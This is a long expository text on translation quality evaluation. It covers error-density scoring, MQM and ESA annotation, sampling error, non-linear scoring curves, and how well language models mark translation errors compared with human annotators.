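When every system translates the same texts, dividing the total penalty by the number of source words doesn't change their ranking, but it matters when the texts differ. For example, WMT's average penalties per segment from 2025 are not comparable with those from years when a segment was one sentence, because the 2025 segments were passages, which can contain more errors.

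### Setting a pass mark

A density of 20 may be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. Lommel and colleagues give the example of a client who accepts at most 5 points per 1,000 words in legal translations, and another who accepts 28 in technical help written by users. *Calibrated* scoring puts both on a common scale. If $d$ is the density, $k$ the highest acceptable density and $t$ the pass mark out of 100, then

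$$\text{calibrated score} = 100 - d \times \frac{100-t}{k}$$

With a pass mark of 90, a text with an error density of 20 fails as a legal translation, with a score of 60, but passes as technical help, with a score of 93. Calibration makes scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't change the ranking of texts of the same type, so it can't improve agreement with people about which of two such translations is better.

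The acceptable density usually comes from people's overall judgements. One organisation quoted by Lommel and colleagues had years of evaluations in which reviewers marked errors but decided freely whether to accept the translation. Reviewers had rejected some translations with two or three errors and accepted others with 20. The organisation calculated the average number of errors at which reviewers began to reject translations, looked for weights that reproduced this threshold, and tested them on new work. The resulting score agrees with reviewers on average, but a single threshold can't reproduce decisions that varied so much.

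### Sampling error in short texts

Companies rarely check a whole translation, so the density they report is an estimate from a sample. If a long translation has five minor errors per 1,000 words and the errors occur independently, the estimate varies by chance as follows.

| Words sampled | Expected errors | Standard deviation of the density |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.25 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.2 |
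| 3,400 | 17 | 1.2 |

A translation with five minor errors per 1,000 words, at one point each, has a true error density of 5. If the errors occur at random, about 29% of 250-word samples would contain none, and 13% would contain at least three, for a density of 12 or more. Severe errors make the estimate less precise because they are rarer and carry more points. If the translation instead had one major error per 1,000 words, worth five points, the true density would still be 5, but 78% of 250-word samples would contain no errors and the rest would have a density of at least 20.

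Gladkoff, Sorokina and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with simulated samples in *Measuring Uncertainty in Translation Quality Evaluation (TQE)*. Lommel and colleagues cite that work and say a stable rating needs a sample of more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. They also point out that real errors depend on one another and are unevenly spread. If errors cluster, the true uncertainty is larger than in the table.

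Lommel and colleagues therefore recommend different methods for different sample sizes, an approach they call *multi-range theory*. For samples below about 250 words, they advise against calculating a quality score and recommend *statistical quality control*, which estimates the risk of accepting a bad translation or rejecting a good one. For medium samples, up to about 5,000 words, they consider an error density usable if the sample is close to the length it was calibrated for. For longer samples, they propose replacing the constant rate with a curve.

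Lommel and colleagues make an exception for short texts that the evaluator checks in full. A complete 250-word leaflet has no sampling error, although annotators may still disagree about its errors. Lommel and colleagues cite the American Translators Association's certification exam as the smallest credible test. Candidates translate two one-page texts, which reduces sampling error, and two reviewers mark each text, which reduces the effect of one reviewer's opinions.

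Lommel and colleagues also conclude that scores for single sentences make no sense, partly because trained linguists often disagree at that level. This is a good reason not to accept or reject a translation because of one sentence, but it is not an argument against WMT's system scores, which are averages over hundreds of segments.

### Whether twice the length allows twice the errors

A raw density score rates two texts as equally good whenever they have the same number of error points per word. Even if the density is measured perfectly, this is correct only if the amount of acceptable error grows in proportion to length, errors with equal weights are equally bad, the position of errors doesn't matter, and all unmarked text is equally good.

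Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, tested proportionality with a questionnaire. They asked quality managers at three large translation programmes how many minor errors they would accept in samples of 1 to 20 pages, at 250 words per page. The managers saw the lengths in random order, without their earlier answers, and had instructions to estimate rather than calculate. The published figures for one institution are:

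| Pages | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors accepted | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Gladkoff and colleagues propose a logarithmic curve for the number of penalty points to accept in a sample of $x$ words:

$$E(x) = a\,\ln(1+bx)$$

An organisation can calculate $a$ and $b$ from the number of points it accepts at two text lengths. In the paper's example, accepting 2 points in 250 words and 5 points in 1,000 words gives $a = 3.688$ and $b = 0.00288$. The table compares this curve with a constant rate of 5 points per 1,000 words.

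| Words | Accepted at a constant rate | Accepted under the curve | Curve, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 10.1 | 2.0 |

A 3,000-word text with 9 points would pass comfortably at the constant rate but narrowly fail under the curve. The curve allows short texts more points than the constant rate does, but both leaflets would still fail with their 5 points.

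For the institution in the earlier table, the logarithmic curve explains 94.5% of the variation in the answers, and a straight line explains about 78%. Both have two adjustable numbers. A straight line that has to pass through zero has only one and explains 4.4%, so comparing the curve with that line exaggerates the curve's advantage.

The managers' answers are exactly proportional to length from two to five pages, at one error per page. They therefore support using an ordinary error density for samples of 500 to 1,250 words, where the fitted curve is slightly off. The answers clearly depart from proportionality for longer texts, since the managers would accept only 8 errors in 20 pages, where one error per page would allow 20.

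Managers at a small number of institutions stated these tolerances for imaginary texts, without reading any translations. The instruction not to calculate may also have led them to think a proportional answer was unwelcome. Gladkoff and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and call for controlled experiments.

In one set of reviews of real translations, the same quality rating corresponded to more penalty points per word in short samples than in long ones. *Rethinking LQE Metrics* (Pantcheva, 2023) analysed just over 8,000 reviews from one project at the translation company RWS, in which reviewers had marked errors and rated overall quality out of 100. A rating of 80 corresponded to 8 penalty points per 1,000 words in samples of 2,000 to 4,000 words, and to 15 per 1,000 words in samples of under 500 words.

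Sampling error could explain part of that difference. Densities from short samples are noisier, and this noise flattens the line relating ratings to densities. If the average rating was above 80, a flatter line would drop to 80 only at a higher density, even if reviewers were equally strict with short and long texts. The samples were also spread very unevenly across size groups, with 84% in one group. Lengths were not assigned at random, so longer samples may have contained different kinds of text.

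A large translation buyer quoted by Lommel and colleagues asked its evaluators to say when a score didn't match their impression. The scores were too harsh for very short samples and too lenient for very long ones. One major error could be enough to fail a single page, but evaluators would fail a seven-page sample at three or four major errors, not seven.

This evidence makes a constant rate doubtful for long texts, but it doesn't establish a logarithmic curve or explain the pattern. Lommel and colleagues suggest that each error makes readers more alert to the next. If so, a tenth error should bother readers more than the first did. Gladkoff and colleagues also cite the Weber–Fechner law, under which people notice a given increase less when there is already a lot of something, so a tenth error should bother readers less than the first.

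The pattern may also have a statistical explanation. A translation that averages one error per page will have three or more on about 8% of its pages, but will almost never have 60 in 20 pages. A manager could therefore reasonably accept a higher error density in a short sample, where it may be due to chance, without perceiving errors any differently. This explains leniency with short samples better than it explains a limit of only 8 errors in 20 pages.

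The new model changes the number of points allowed for a given length, but it keeps part of the linearity assumption, because each point within a text still lowers the score by the same amount. Testing that assumption would require ratings of texts of equal length with different numbers of errors.

### Whether equal penalties are equally bad

The leaflets show that errors with equal penalties can do very different harm. A different set of weights would give those two texts different scores, but no fixed set suits every purpose. *Preliminary Stage*, part of an online MQM tutorial, explains that the same error may be critical in one project and minor in another. Lommel and colleagues allow for this with separate weights for error types. A client might give accuracy more weight in legal texts and style more weight in advertising. Many companies also fail any text with a critical error, whatever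 the text's error density.

How severely people judge an error can also depend on what they can see. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), participants rating image descriptions judged a wrong colour or a wrong type of object more severely when they could see the image. Readers who can't see the source text may similarly underestimate how serious a mistranslation is. A score with fixed weights reflects this difference only if the annotator chooses a different severity level.

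### Position and unmarked text

A sum of penalties does not depend on where the errors are. Severity can partly correct for this, since Freitag and colleagues' definition of a major error includes errors that mislead because they are in a visible or important part of the text. If the annotator considers position, a mistake in a headline may add 5 penalty points when the same mistake in the last paragraph adds 1. Severity does not correct for clustering. Ten minor errors on one page of a ten-page report give the same density as one on each page, although an editor might fix the first report by retranslating a single page.

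Researchers could test directly how much an error's position matters to readers by putting the same error in different places in a text and asking readers to rate each version overall. Neither Lommel and colleagues nor Gladkoff and colleagues did this, so their work shows only that the formula does not account for position.

The assumption about unmarked text fails more clearly. An error score can't distinguish the stilted but error-free sentence in the ESA tutorial from an elegant translation, and ties between translations without marked errors were common in WMT's 2022 MQM data. Unmarked text may also contain errors that the annotator missed.

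Text with no marked errors also lowers a translation's error density. If someone adds 250 words of correct legal boilerplate to the dangerous leaflet, its density falls from 20 to 10, although its error score stays at 5 and patients still get the wrong instruction. Length may affect automatic scores in less simple ways. *Penalizing Length* (2025) reports that the scores of reference-free metrics depended on length even for translations without errors. When the researchers appended correct segments, MetricX-24's score fluctuated less if the text started with a major error, while a minor error at the start made little difference.

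### What the marks are good for

Despite these problems, marked errors contain information that an overall rating lacks. A rating of 70 out of 100 may give a translator nothing specific to dispute. An MQM error list can record each error's location, wording, type, severity and cause, so the translator can dispute a particular mark and an evaluator can recalculate the score without it.

Evaluators can also change the weights without paying for new annotation. Freitag and colleagues regard a set of marked errors as a basis for many scores, depending on which errors matter for a given use. *TermJudge*, for instance, recalculates its results under 4,096 combinations of weights from the same saved labels. Evaluators can change how a score adjusts for length just as easily, as long as the data include the length of each text.

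The marks also help developers see what to improve. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese–English data, the better of two human translations averaged an error score of 3.43 per segment, and the best machine system averaged 5.03. Minor errors added almost the same amount to each score, 0.74 and 0.79 points, while major errors added 2.71 and 4.26. About three quarters of the total gap came from accuracy rather than fluency. Unlike two overall ratings, this breakdown lets a developer conclude that improving the system's style would do little to close the gap.

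Finally, marking errors makes it harder to give a translation a low score carelessly. A rater can give it 40 out of 100 after a quick glance, but an annotator has to mark errors to lower its score. Careless high scores are still possible, because an annotator who reads carelessly and marks nothing gives the translation a perfect score.

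## Where error counts and overall ratings of translations disagree

An error score and an overall rating of the same translation may disagree because someone read it carelessly. Careful readers also disagree when they value different things. In that case, the formula for the error score often gives too much or too little weight to something readers care about, such as style.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

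In 2021, Freitag and colleagues had different groups of people judge the same translations from WMT's 2020 evaluation. They used 1,418 segments for English–German and 2,000 for Chinese–English, and compared ten "systems" in each language pair, including three sets of human translations for English–German and two for Chinese–English.

Six professional translators marked errors with MQM and six others gave overall ratings from 0 to 6, with three people from each group judging each segment. Crowd workers also rated each segment once on the 0–6 scale. WMT had already collected ratings from 0 to 100. Researchers and translators had rated the English–German translations against the source, and crowd workers had rated the Chinese–English translations against a reference.

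For each set of overall ratings, the table shows how many pairs of systems rank in the same order as they do under the MQM scores, based on the published averages.

| Overall ratings | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators, 0–6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| WMT, 0–100 | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

WMT's Chinese–English ratings did no better than a random order, which would match about half of the pairs. The human translation came last of nine in those ratings, while both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine system.

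Professionals who gave a single number ranked the systems in almost exactly the same order as MQM, so asking for a single number was not the main problem. The crowd workers seem to have overlooked mistakes. For English–German, both groups gave the best human translation more than 5 points on average, but the crowd gave the worst system 4.85 and the professionals gave it 3.32. Having fewer ratings per segment makes crowd averages noisier, but it wouldn't push them all toward the top of the scale.

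One of the German human translations was a reference that linguists had heavily paraphrased. WMT's raters put it last of ten, the crowd put it fifth, and both groups of professionals put it third, ahead of all the machine systems. This supports the earlier suspicion that some raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. MQM offers some protection against this bias because raters must mark an error before lowering the score.

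Freitag and colleagues also argue that MQM separates similar systems better than professional ratings do. Two of the Chinese–English systems were 0.04 points apart in the ratings and 0.29 apart under MQM. But the scales differ, and as a share of the distance between the best and worst systems, the gap is 9% in the ratings and 12% under MQM, so this example shows only a small advantage. The two groups of professionals disagreed much more about individual segments, where Kendall's tau was about 0.5, than about systems.

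Automatic metrics looked better or worse depending on which human ratings they were compared with. For the English–German machine systems, the metrics' average tau was 0.44 with WMT's ratings and 0.64 with MQM, so careless ratings had made the metrics look worse than they were. But when human translations were included, the average tau with MQM fell to 0.12, because the metrics underrated the translations that professionals considered best.

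### Errors that annotators notice but do not mark

In ESA, the same person marks a translation's errors and gives it an overall rating. Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English–German translations by 12 machine systems and a human translator, taken from WMT's 2023 evaluation. A group of bilingual speakers and a group of translators used ESA, and experienced MQM annotators repeated the MQM evaluation. The researchers measured how well each score agreed with WMT's original MQM scores for individual segments.

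| Annotators | Errors marked per segment | Tau of the chosen score | Tau of the score computed from the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA, bilingual speakers | 0.45 | 0.227 | 0.170 |
| ESA, translators | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.236 |
| MQM, repeated | 0.53 | – | 0.189 |

The overall scores that ESA annotators chose agreed better with WMT's error scores than did scores computed from the errors they marked. The difference was larger in the group that marked fewer errors. WMT's original annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment, so the later groups left many faults unmarked. A score computed from so few marks is often zero, which makes many translations look equally good. The chosen score can still reflect a fault that the annotator noticed but didn't mark.

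The overall scores that annotators gave in ESA and a repeat of the MQM evaluation each put 74 of 78 pairs of translation systems in the same order as WMT's MQM evaluation. Scores computed from the errors marked in ESA agreed with WMT's MQM less often.

A test with planted errors suggests that annotators lower their scores for errors they don't mark. The researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, which produced sentences like "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA annotators scored the undamaged version higher in 86% of cases but marked the damage in only 56%, so in at least 30% of cases they scored the damaged version lower without marking the damage. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but the average score fell by 27 points. MQM annotators marked the damage more often, in 76% of cases, and scored the undamaged version higher in 78%.

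If annotators mark few errors, the overall score they give is therefore more credible than one computed from their marks. This doesn't apply to thorough annotation like WMT's original MQM, which Kocmi and colleagues used as the standard. But when trained MQM annotators repeated their work two months later, their new marks overlapped with their earlier ones in only about 30% of cases.

Annotators mark errors more consistently when they can compare translations. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators evaluate news translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. For any given translation, the same three people did all three evaluations. The researchers chose pairs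 of systems with similar quality, five pairs each for Chinese–English and English–German.

| Measure | Language pair | One at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors marked in both translations | Chinese–English | 27% | 68% |
| | English–German | 45% | 79% |
| Pairs with equal error scores | Chinese–English | 7% | 17% |
| | English–German | 7% | 12% |

When annotators worked on one translation at a time, they often marked a mistake in one system's output and missed the same mistake in the other's, so the error scores differed even though the mistake was the same. When the same annotators marked Chinese–English translations side by side, they also found accuracy errors they had missed before. They did this about a year later, so some of the improvement may come from experience. Contrastive ESA also shows annotators several outputs together, but Zouhar and colleagues found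 that annotators marked fewer errors this way.

More consistent marking also brought error scores closer to preferences. Error scores agreed with preferences on 55% of translation pairs when annotators marked one translation at a time, and on 63% when they marked the two side by side. Unrelated judgements with the same numbers of ties would agree on roughly 40%. Inconsistent marking therefore explains some of the disagreement, but much remains even with the same annotators and layout.

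Song and colleagues compared a human German translation with one by GPT-4. When annotators saw one translation at a time, the human translation had a significantly better error score. When they saw the two side by side, the error scores were almost equal, but they still significantly preferred the human translation when they chose without marking errors. The number of errors can hardly explain that preference, although the comparison covers only one pair of systems on 104 segments.

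### Style and voice

The case against error counts is strongest for literature. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) collected 188 paragraphs from literary works with published human translations, and had nine machine systems translate them. One student per language pair marked errors with MQM and gave ratings from 0 to 6 that emphasised style. The students also picked the best and the worst of four or five translations, a method called *best–worst scaling*. Professional translators rated a sample from 0 to 6 and marked errors and good passages in their own way.

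The human translation ranked ahead of the best machine systems, such as GPT-4o and DeepL, in 42.7% of paragraphs by the students' MQM scores, 42.5% by their ratings and 82.1% by their best–worst choices. It ranked ahead in 94.4% by the professionals' ratings.

These figures combine the effects of procedure and expertise. The professionals covered only three of the four language pairs, and the table gives averages for those three.

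| Raters | Marking errors | Rating from 0 to 6 | Best–worst scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 47% | 48% | 78% |
| Professionals | 63% | 94% | – |

Students favoured the human translation about equally often whether they marked errors or gave overall ratings. Professionals favoured it much more often when they gave ratings than when they marked errors. Their rate was 46 points higher than the students' for ratings but only 16 points higher for error marking. An overall rating therefore seems to reveal literary quality only if the rater can recognise it, while error marking uses only part of an expert's judgement.

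The students did well with best–worst scaling, which shows that the procedure matters too, but the comparison favours this method because ties counted against the human translation and best–worst scaling doesn't allow a tie for best. Such ties are often possible under MQM, since 16.6% of GPT-4o's outputs had no marked errors. With ratings, a student who slightly preferred the human translation might still have given both translations a 5.

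The professional results are also less certain than the percentages make them look, because they seem to come from about 15 paragraphs, with the human translation ahead in 14 by the ratings and in nine by the marks. The professionals didn't use MQM, either. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the number of errors from the number of good passages, without categories or severities.

They also assume that the human translation is the better one. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) supports this in general, reporting that readers still prefer human translations of literature. But GPT-4o may have translated some paragraphs better, and a procedure that always favours the human translation would be wrong about those. Averaged over all paragraphs, every procedure ranked the human translations first. Student MQM made the gap look small, though, with 1.3 penalty points per sentence for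 the human translations and 1.7 for GPT-4o. The professionals' average ratings were 5.0 for the human translations and 3.2 for GPT-4o.

Translations with similar error scores can receive different overall ratings, as happened with a paragraph from Thomas Mann's *Death in Venice*. GPT-4o's version begins "Of this dream, the afflicted one awoke unnerved, shattered, and powerless", while a published translation has "The stricken man awoke from his dream unnerved and shaken". GPT-4o's paragraph received 0.6 penalty points per sentence and an overall rating of 5, and the published one received 0.4 points and a rating of 6. Google Translate's penalty was not much higher, at 0.8 points per sentence, but its overall rating was only 3.

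Annotators may mark good decisions as errors. A Chinese translator changed "griffins" in an English novel to "monsters" because griffins mean little to Chinese readers, and a student annotator marked this as an accuracy error. Professional translators told the researchers that they sometimes omit or change details on purpose.

MQM already has some style categories, though it could include more. The students could mark awkward, inconsistent or unidiomatic style and the wrong level of formality. In the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues, awkward style made up 14.6% of all English–German marks, but annotators rated fewer than one in twenty of those errors as major. They also applied the categories unevenly. One annotator's marks for style and everything else outside accuracy and fluency added up to an average of 0.63 points per segment, and another's to 0.32.

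Style categories help detect clumsy writing. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) tested ways of having language models revise their own literary translations. Professionals marked MQM errors in more than a million words of translation and also rated the translations from 0 to 100. The same method brought the largest improvement on both measures for all four models, and the gains were most reliable in fluency, style and terminology. However, the same annotators provided both measures, so the agreement between the measures isn't independent evidence.

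More error categories could lower the score of awkward prose, but they wouldn't distinguish competent prose from excellent prose or stop an annotator from marking "monsters" as an error. A scheme could add points for successful solutions, but the professionals had marked those too, and their marks still favoured the human translation less often than their ratings did. In *LiTransProQA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues instead have a language model answer questions about a literary translation. For style and voice, the evidence so far favours a professional's overall rating or direct comparison over an error score.

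### Accuracy against naturalness

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* that a single score can't fully describe a translation system. They use the example of the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", which says that the speaker's teacher is nice and is a woman. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits the teacher's gender, while "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds odd.

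They define the accuracy $A(Q)$ of a system $Q$ as how well its translations match the meaning of the source or reference on average. Naturalness, $N(Q)$, depends on everything the system writes. It is highest when nobody could tell the whole collection of translations from texts originally written in the target language. The best accuracy that a system with naturalness of at least $n$ can reach is

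$$A^*(n) = \max_{Q:\,N(Q)\ge n} A(Q)$$

This value can't rise as $n$ increases, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from, though that alone doesn't prove that it falls. Flamich and colleagues argue that it almost always does, because the most accurate translations depend on the source texts and would match ordinary writing in the target language only by coincidence. For instance, a system that kept every detail of German would write "female teacher" far more often than English authors do. Under a further mathematical condition, the value also falls faster as $n$ increases, so the last gains in naturalness require giving up the most accuracy.

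The theorem applies to a system's output as a whole, and many individual translations are both accurate and natural. WMT's 2024 MQM data fit the theory. Among weak systems, the more accurate ones also tended to be more fluent, but among the best systems, the more accurate ones tended to be less fluent. This is partly an effect of selection, because if no system is better than a given one in both respects, any system that is more accurate must be less fluent.

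The translation company Unbabel had clearly tuned its system on COMET. The system led the automatic rankings, and human annotators gave it strong accuracy scores, but its fluency was weaker and people judged other systems better overall.

MQM assigns a fixed penalty to each kind of error, and in practice most of the penalty comes from accuracy errors. In the 2021 English–German data, they accounted for 62% of the machine systems' penalty points, and fluency errors for 13%. Annotators considered 24% of accuracy errors major, but only 2% of fluency errors. Human translators lost more points than machines for adding words not in the source, and in Chinese–English also for leaving things out. Freitag and colleagues suggest that translators may give up some accuracy to make the text more fluent. That choice loses points under MQM, but a reader giving an overall rating might approve of it.

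Whether to trust the error score or the overall rating depends on how the text will be used. An error score dominated by accuracy suits a contract, where a missing detail can be costly, but a reader's rating is better evidence for a novel. Reporting accuracy and fluency separately, as Flamich and colleagues recommend, lets users weigh the two for their own purposes.

The balance also affects which automatic metric seems best. Suppose an MQM evaluation gives three systems these penalties:

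| System | Accuracy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

A metric that detects only accuracy errors ranks the systems perfectly, and one that detects only fluency errors ranks them backwards. If the accuracy penalties were 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, the totals would be 2.5, 2.2 and 1.9, and the fluency metric would rank the systems perfectly. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) points out that the overall ranking mostly follows whichever quality differs more among the systems in the test. In recent WMT data, this has favoured metrics that focus on accuracy.

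Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, measure the balance with

$$\beta = \frac{\text{variance of accuracy penalties}}{\text{variance of accuracy penalties} + \text{variance of fluency penalties}}$$

In the example, $\beta$ is 0.94 with the accuracy penalties in the table and 0.14 with the alternative ones. Shayegh and Kazemi change $\beta$ in a real evaluation by giving some systems more weight than others, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. In soft pairwise accuracy, each pair of systems then counts in proportion to the product of their weights.

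They applied this method to versions of MetricX and xCOMET. The ranking of the metrics changed repeatedly as $\beta$ varied on WMT's 2023 Chinese–English data, but stayed largely the same on the 2024 English–German data. They chose these two datasets to illustrate both outcomes, so the results don't show how common either is. The method is also limited by how varied the systems in the data are. If they all differ mainly in accuracy, an evaluation that favours fluency would have to rely on very few of them.

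A value of $\beta$ doesn't mean the same thing in every dataset, so there is no standard setting for legal or literary texts. Shayegh and Kazemi suggest writing a few pairs of translations in which one is slightly more accurate and the other slightly more fluent, and deciding which is better for the intended use. Evaluators can then adjust $\beta$ until the evaluation favours metrics that score the chosen translations higher. Even with $\beta$ fixed, removing systems at random changed the ranking of metrics, so the balance between accuracy and fluency is only one reason these rankings are unstable.

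### Severity, small faults and cohesion

A formula with two severity levels can't reflect every difference in how serious errors are. In examples from Kocmi and colleagues, an ESA annotator gave 86 to a translation that left out a speaker's label and 35 to one that mistranslated the title of the game *Tomb Raider*. Each had one error, for which the usual formula could subtract only 1 or 5 points. A third translation used the wrong verb for entering a place. The annotator marked this mistake twice because it affected two words, so the formula would have counted two errors, but the annotator still gave the translation 70.

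When an error count and an overall rating disagree, the rating is more credible if the rater knows what the text is for. A rater who doesn't might give a high score to a smoothly written medicine leaflet with one wrong dosage. The marked error is then better evidence than the rating, because someone who knows the risk can decide how serious the error is.

An error score can also miss the combined effect of many small faults. A cap on marks per segment leaves some of them out, and the students in the literary study were told to mark a repeated error only once. A translation that uses the same awkward construction in every sentence may therefore lose one point, although readers would probably find it tiresome. If annotators mark every instance, the error score is the better guide to how much editing the text needs. An overall rating is better evidence of how the text reads, especially if the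 rater has just gone through the errors, as in ESA.

Cohesion problems are harder to mark because they often have no single location. A name, a tense or the tone may change between sentences that are each correct. MQM has categories for inconsistency, but in 2021 inconsistent language and inconsistent terminology together made up only about 0.4% of the English–German marks and 1.1% of the Chinese–English ones. Such problems may have been rare, or annotators who concentrated on one segment at a time may not have noticed them.

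In *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation*, Karpinska and Iyyer (2023) had GPT-3.5 translate literary paragraphs either whole or sentence by sentence. Translators working in 18 language pairs marked errors and chose the better version, and the results favoured translating whole paragraphs. Some of the improvement may come from better cohesion, and some from context that helped the model interpret individual words.

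Overall ratings of single segments can miss the same problems, so they are not necessarily more credible than error counts here. Readers who judge a long passage as a whole would provide the best evidence, but this is expensive and demanding. Zhang and colleagues tried samples of several paragraphs but did not continue, partly because the task was too complex for their student evaluators.

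## Error counts produced by language models

Professional error annotation is slow and expensive, so researchers have language models mark the errors instead. Researchers can judge a model by whether it finds the errors that people find, and by whether a score computed from its marks ranks translations as people do. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### From a marked error to a score

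Some automatic annotators are general-purpose models given suitable instructions. The best-known examples, GEMBA-MQM and AutoMQM, date from 2023. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) describes their prompts as concise MQM-style instructions that work for any language, with a few annotated examples. Other annotators are trained on human annotations. xCOMET, trained on MQM data, scores the whole text and marks error spans. Juraska and colleagues trained GemSpanEval, a version of Google's open model Gemma 3, to output error spans with severities and categories.

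Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, used a prompt that contains the annotation guidelines, the source, the translation and a request for a list of errors in a fixed format. For "The dog stayed inside", the faulty translation of the German sentence about the dog that ran out, a good answer would list one error, with the category "mistranslation", the severity "major", the words "stayed inside" and the positions of their first and last characters. An ordinary program then adds up the penalties, which gives an error score of 5 under the weights of WMT (2025). In its 2026 evaluation, WMT by default also converted the error spans that participants submitted into scores and entered them in the score-prediction task.

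Models are bad at counting characters. For every model Almaghout and colleagues tested, at least 80% of the character positions it reported for errors did not match the words it had quoted. The researchers therefore searched the text for the quoted words and used the first match, which may be the wrong place if the words occur more than once. The position does not affect the penalty, but it affects whether the model's error counts as the same one a person marked.

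### Do models find the errors that people find?

WMT tested this in 2025 in Task 2, its error-detection task, using *character-level F1*, in which precision and recall are shares of marked characters instead of words. If the model marks $m$ characters, the human annotator marks $h$, and $o$ characters are in both sets,

$$F_1 = \frac{2o}{m+h}$$

*Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) gives an overlapping character full credit if the two severities match and half credit if they differ. Suppose a person marks "stayed inside" (13 characters, including the space) as one major error. The table shows how different marks by a model would score.

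| Marked by the model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stayed inside", major | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| "stayed" and "inside", both major | 100% | 92% | 96% | 10 |
| The whole sentence, major | 59% | 100% | 74% | 5 |
| "inside", major | 100% | 46% | 63% | 5 |
| "inside", minor | 50% | 23% | 32% | 1 |

Splitting the error in two barely changes F1 but doubles the penalty. Marking only "inside" lowers F1 to 63% but leaves the penalty unchanged. A model can therefore have a high F1 and a misleading error score, or a low F1 and an accurate error score.

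Almaghout and colleagues report that the best entries in Task 2, all of them language models, reached an F1 of only 9–13%, compared with 47% for human annotators. They also ran four other models on three datasets. Their F1 does not depend on error categories, and the human figures measure how well two rounds of human annotation matched.

| Data | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
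|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2023, two language pairs, MQM | 43% | 39% | 31% | 27% | 35% |
| Web pages, 70 language pairs, MQM | 28% | 25% | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| WMT 2025, 14 language pairs, ESA | 43% | 17% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

The models matched human annotators much more closely on the MQM data than on the ESA data. They may have seen the 2023 MQM annotations in training, but not the ESA annotations of web pages, because Apple, the researchers' employer, has never published those annotations.

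Part of the gap between models and humans on the ESA data comes from differences in how much text they mark. ESA annotators may highlight the general area of an error, so two of them can notice the same mistake and mark different characters. When Almaghout and colleagues counted an overlap of even one character as a match, the models' F1 rose to 30–31% and the human F1 rose only to 45%, which closed about half of the gap.

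The many translations into Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic also widen the gap. Annotators consistently followed their instructions to mark the whole of such a text and score it zero, while the models had the same instructions but gave these translations high scores. But this can't explain most of the gap. Even if people had agreed perfectly on Arabic, and it counted as one of 14 language pairs, their average agreement on the other 13 would still be about 39%.

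Models had the most trouble with small errors. On the 2023 data, the F1 for major errors was 45% between people and 41–43% for three of the four models. For minor errors, it was 33% between people and 12–17% for the models, and for punctuation errors it was 28% between people and 2–6% for the models. Missing a minor error changes the score by only one point, but Almaghout and colleagues point out that which of two good systems is better increasingly depends on minor errors.

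### When people are an easy standard to match

The 70 language pairs in the web data comprise 19 from English, 19 into English and 32 without English. Two different annotators marked each translation, which was usually several paragraphs long. To compare the resulting scores, Almaghout and colleagues used *Krippendorff's alpha*,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two annotators' scores for the same text, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between scores picked at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative if annotators systematically disagree. The researchers then replaced each human round in turn with the model's annotations and averaged the results.

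Most models agreed with people on the number of major errors at least as well as people agreed with each other, on average in all three groups of language pairs. Most models did significantly worse on minor errors. The table shows the result for the full MQM score.

| Model | Language pairs where the model agreed with people significantly better than people did with each other | Significantly worse |
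|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 of 70 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 of 70 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 of 70 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 of 70 | 55 |

Gemini's result is less impressive than it looks because 20 of its 25 wins were in the language pairs without English, where human annotators agreed least. Alpha, which measures agreement, was below 0.667, a common minimum for tentative conclusions, for nearly all language pairs and all combinations of annotators.

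A single careless round of annotation can make a model appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other. Suppose one round is careful, the other is random, and the model's alpha is 0.4 with the careful round and 0 with the random one. The model's average is then 0.2, while alpha between the two human rounds is about 0, so the model scores higher even though it agrees only modestly with the careful round. Something like this seems to have happened for English–Hindi and English–Thai, where agreement between people was negative or close to zero and Gemini agreed far better with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest using models to flag rounds that need checking, which seems a better use of this result than replacing the annotators.

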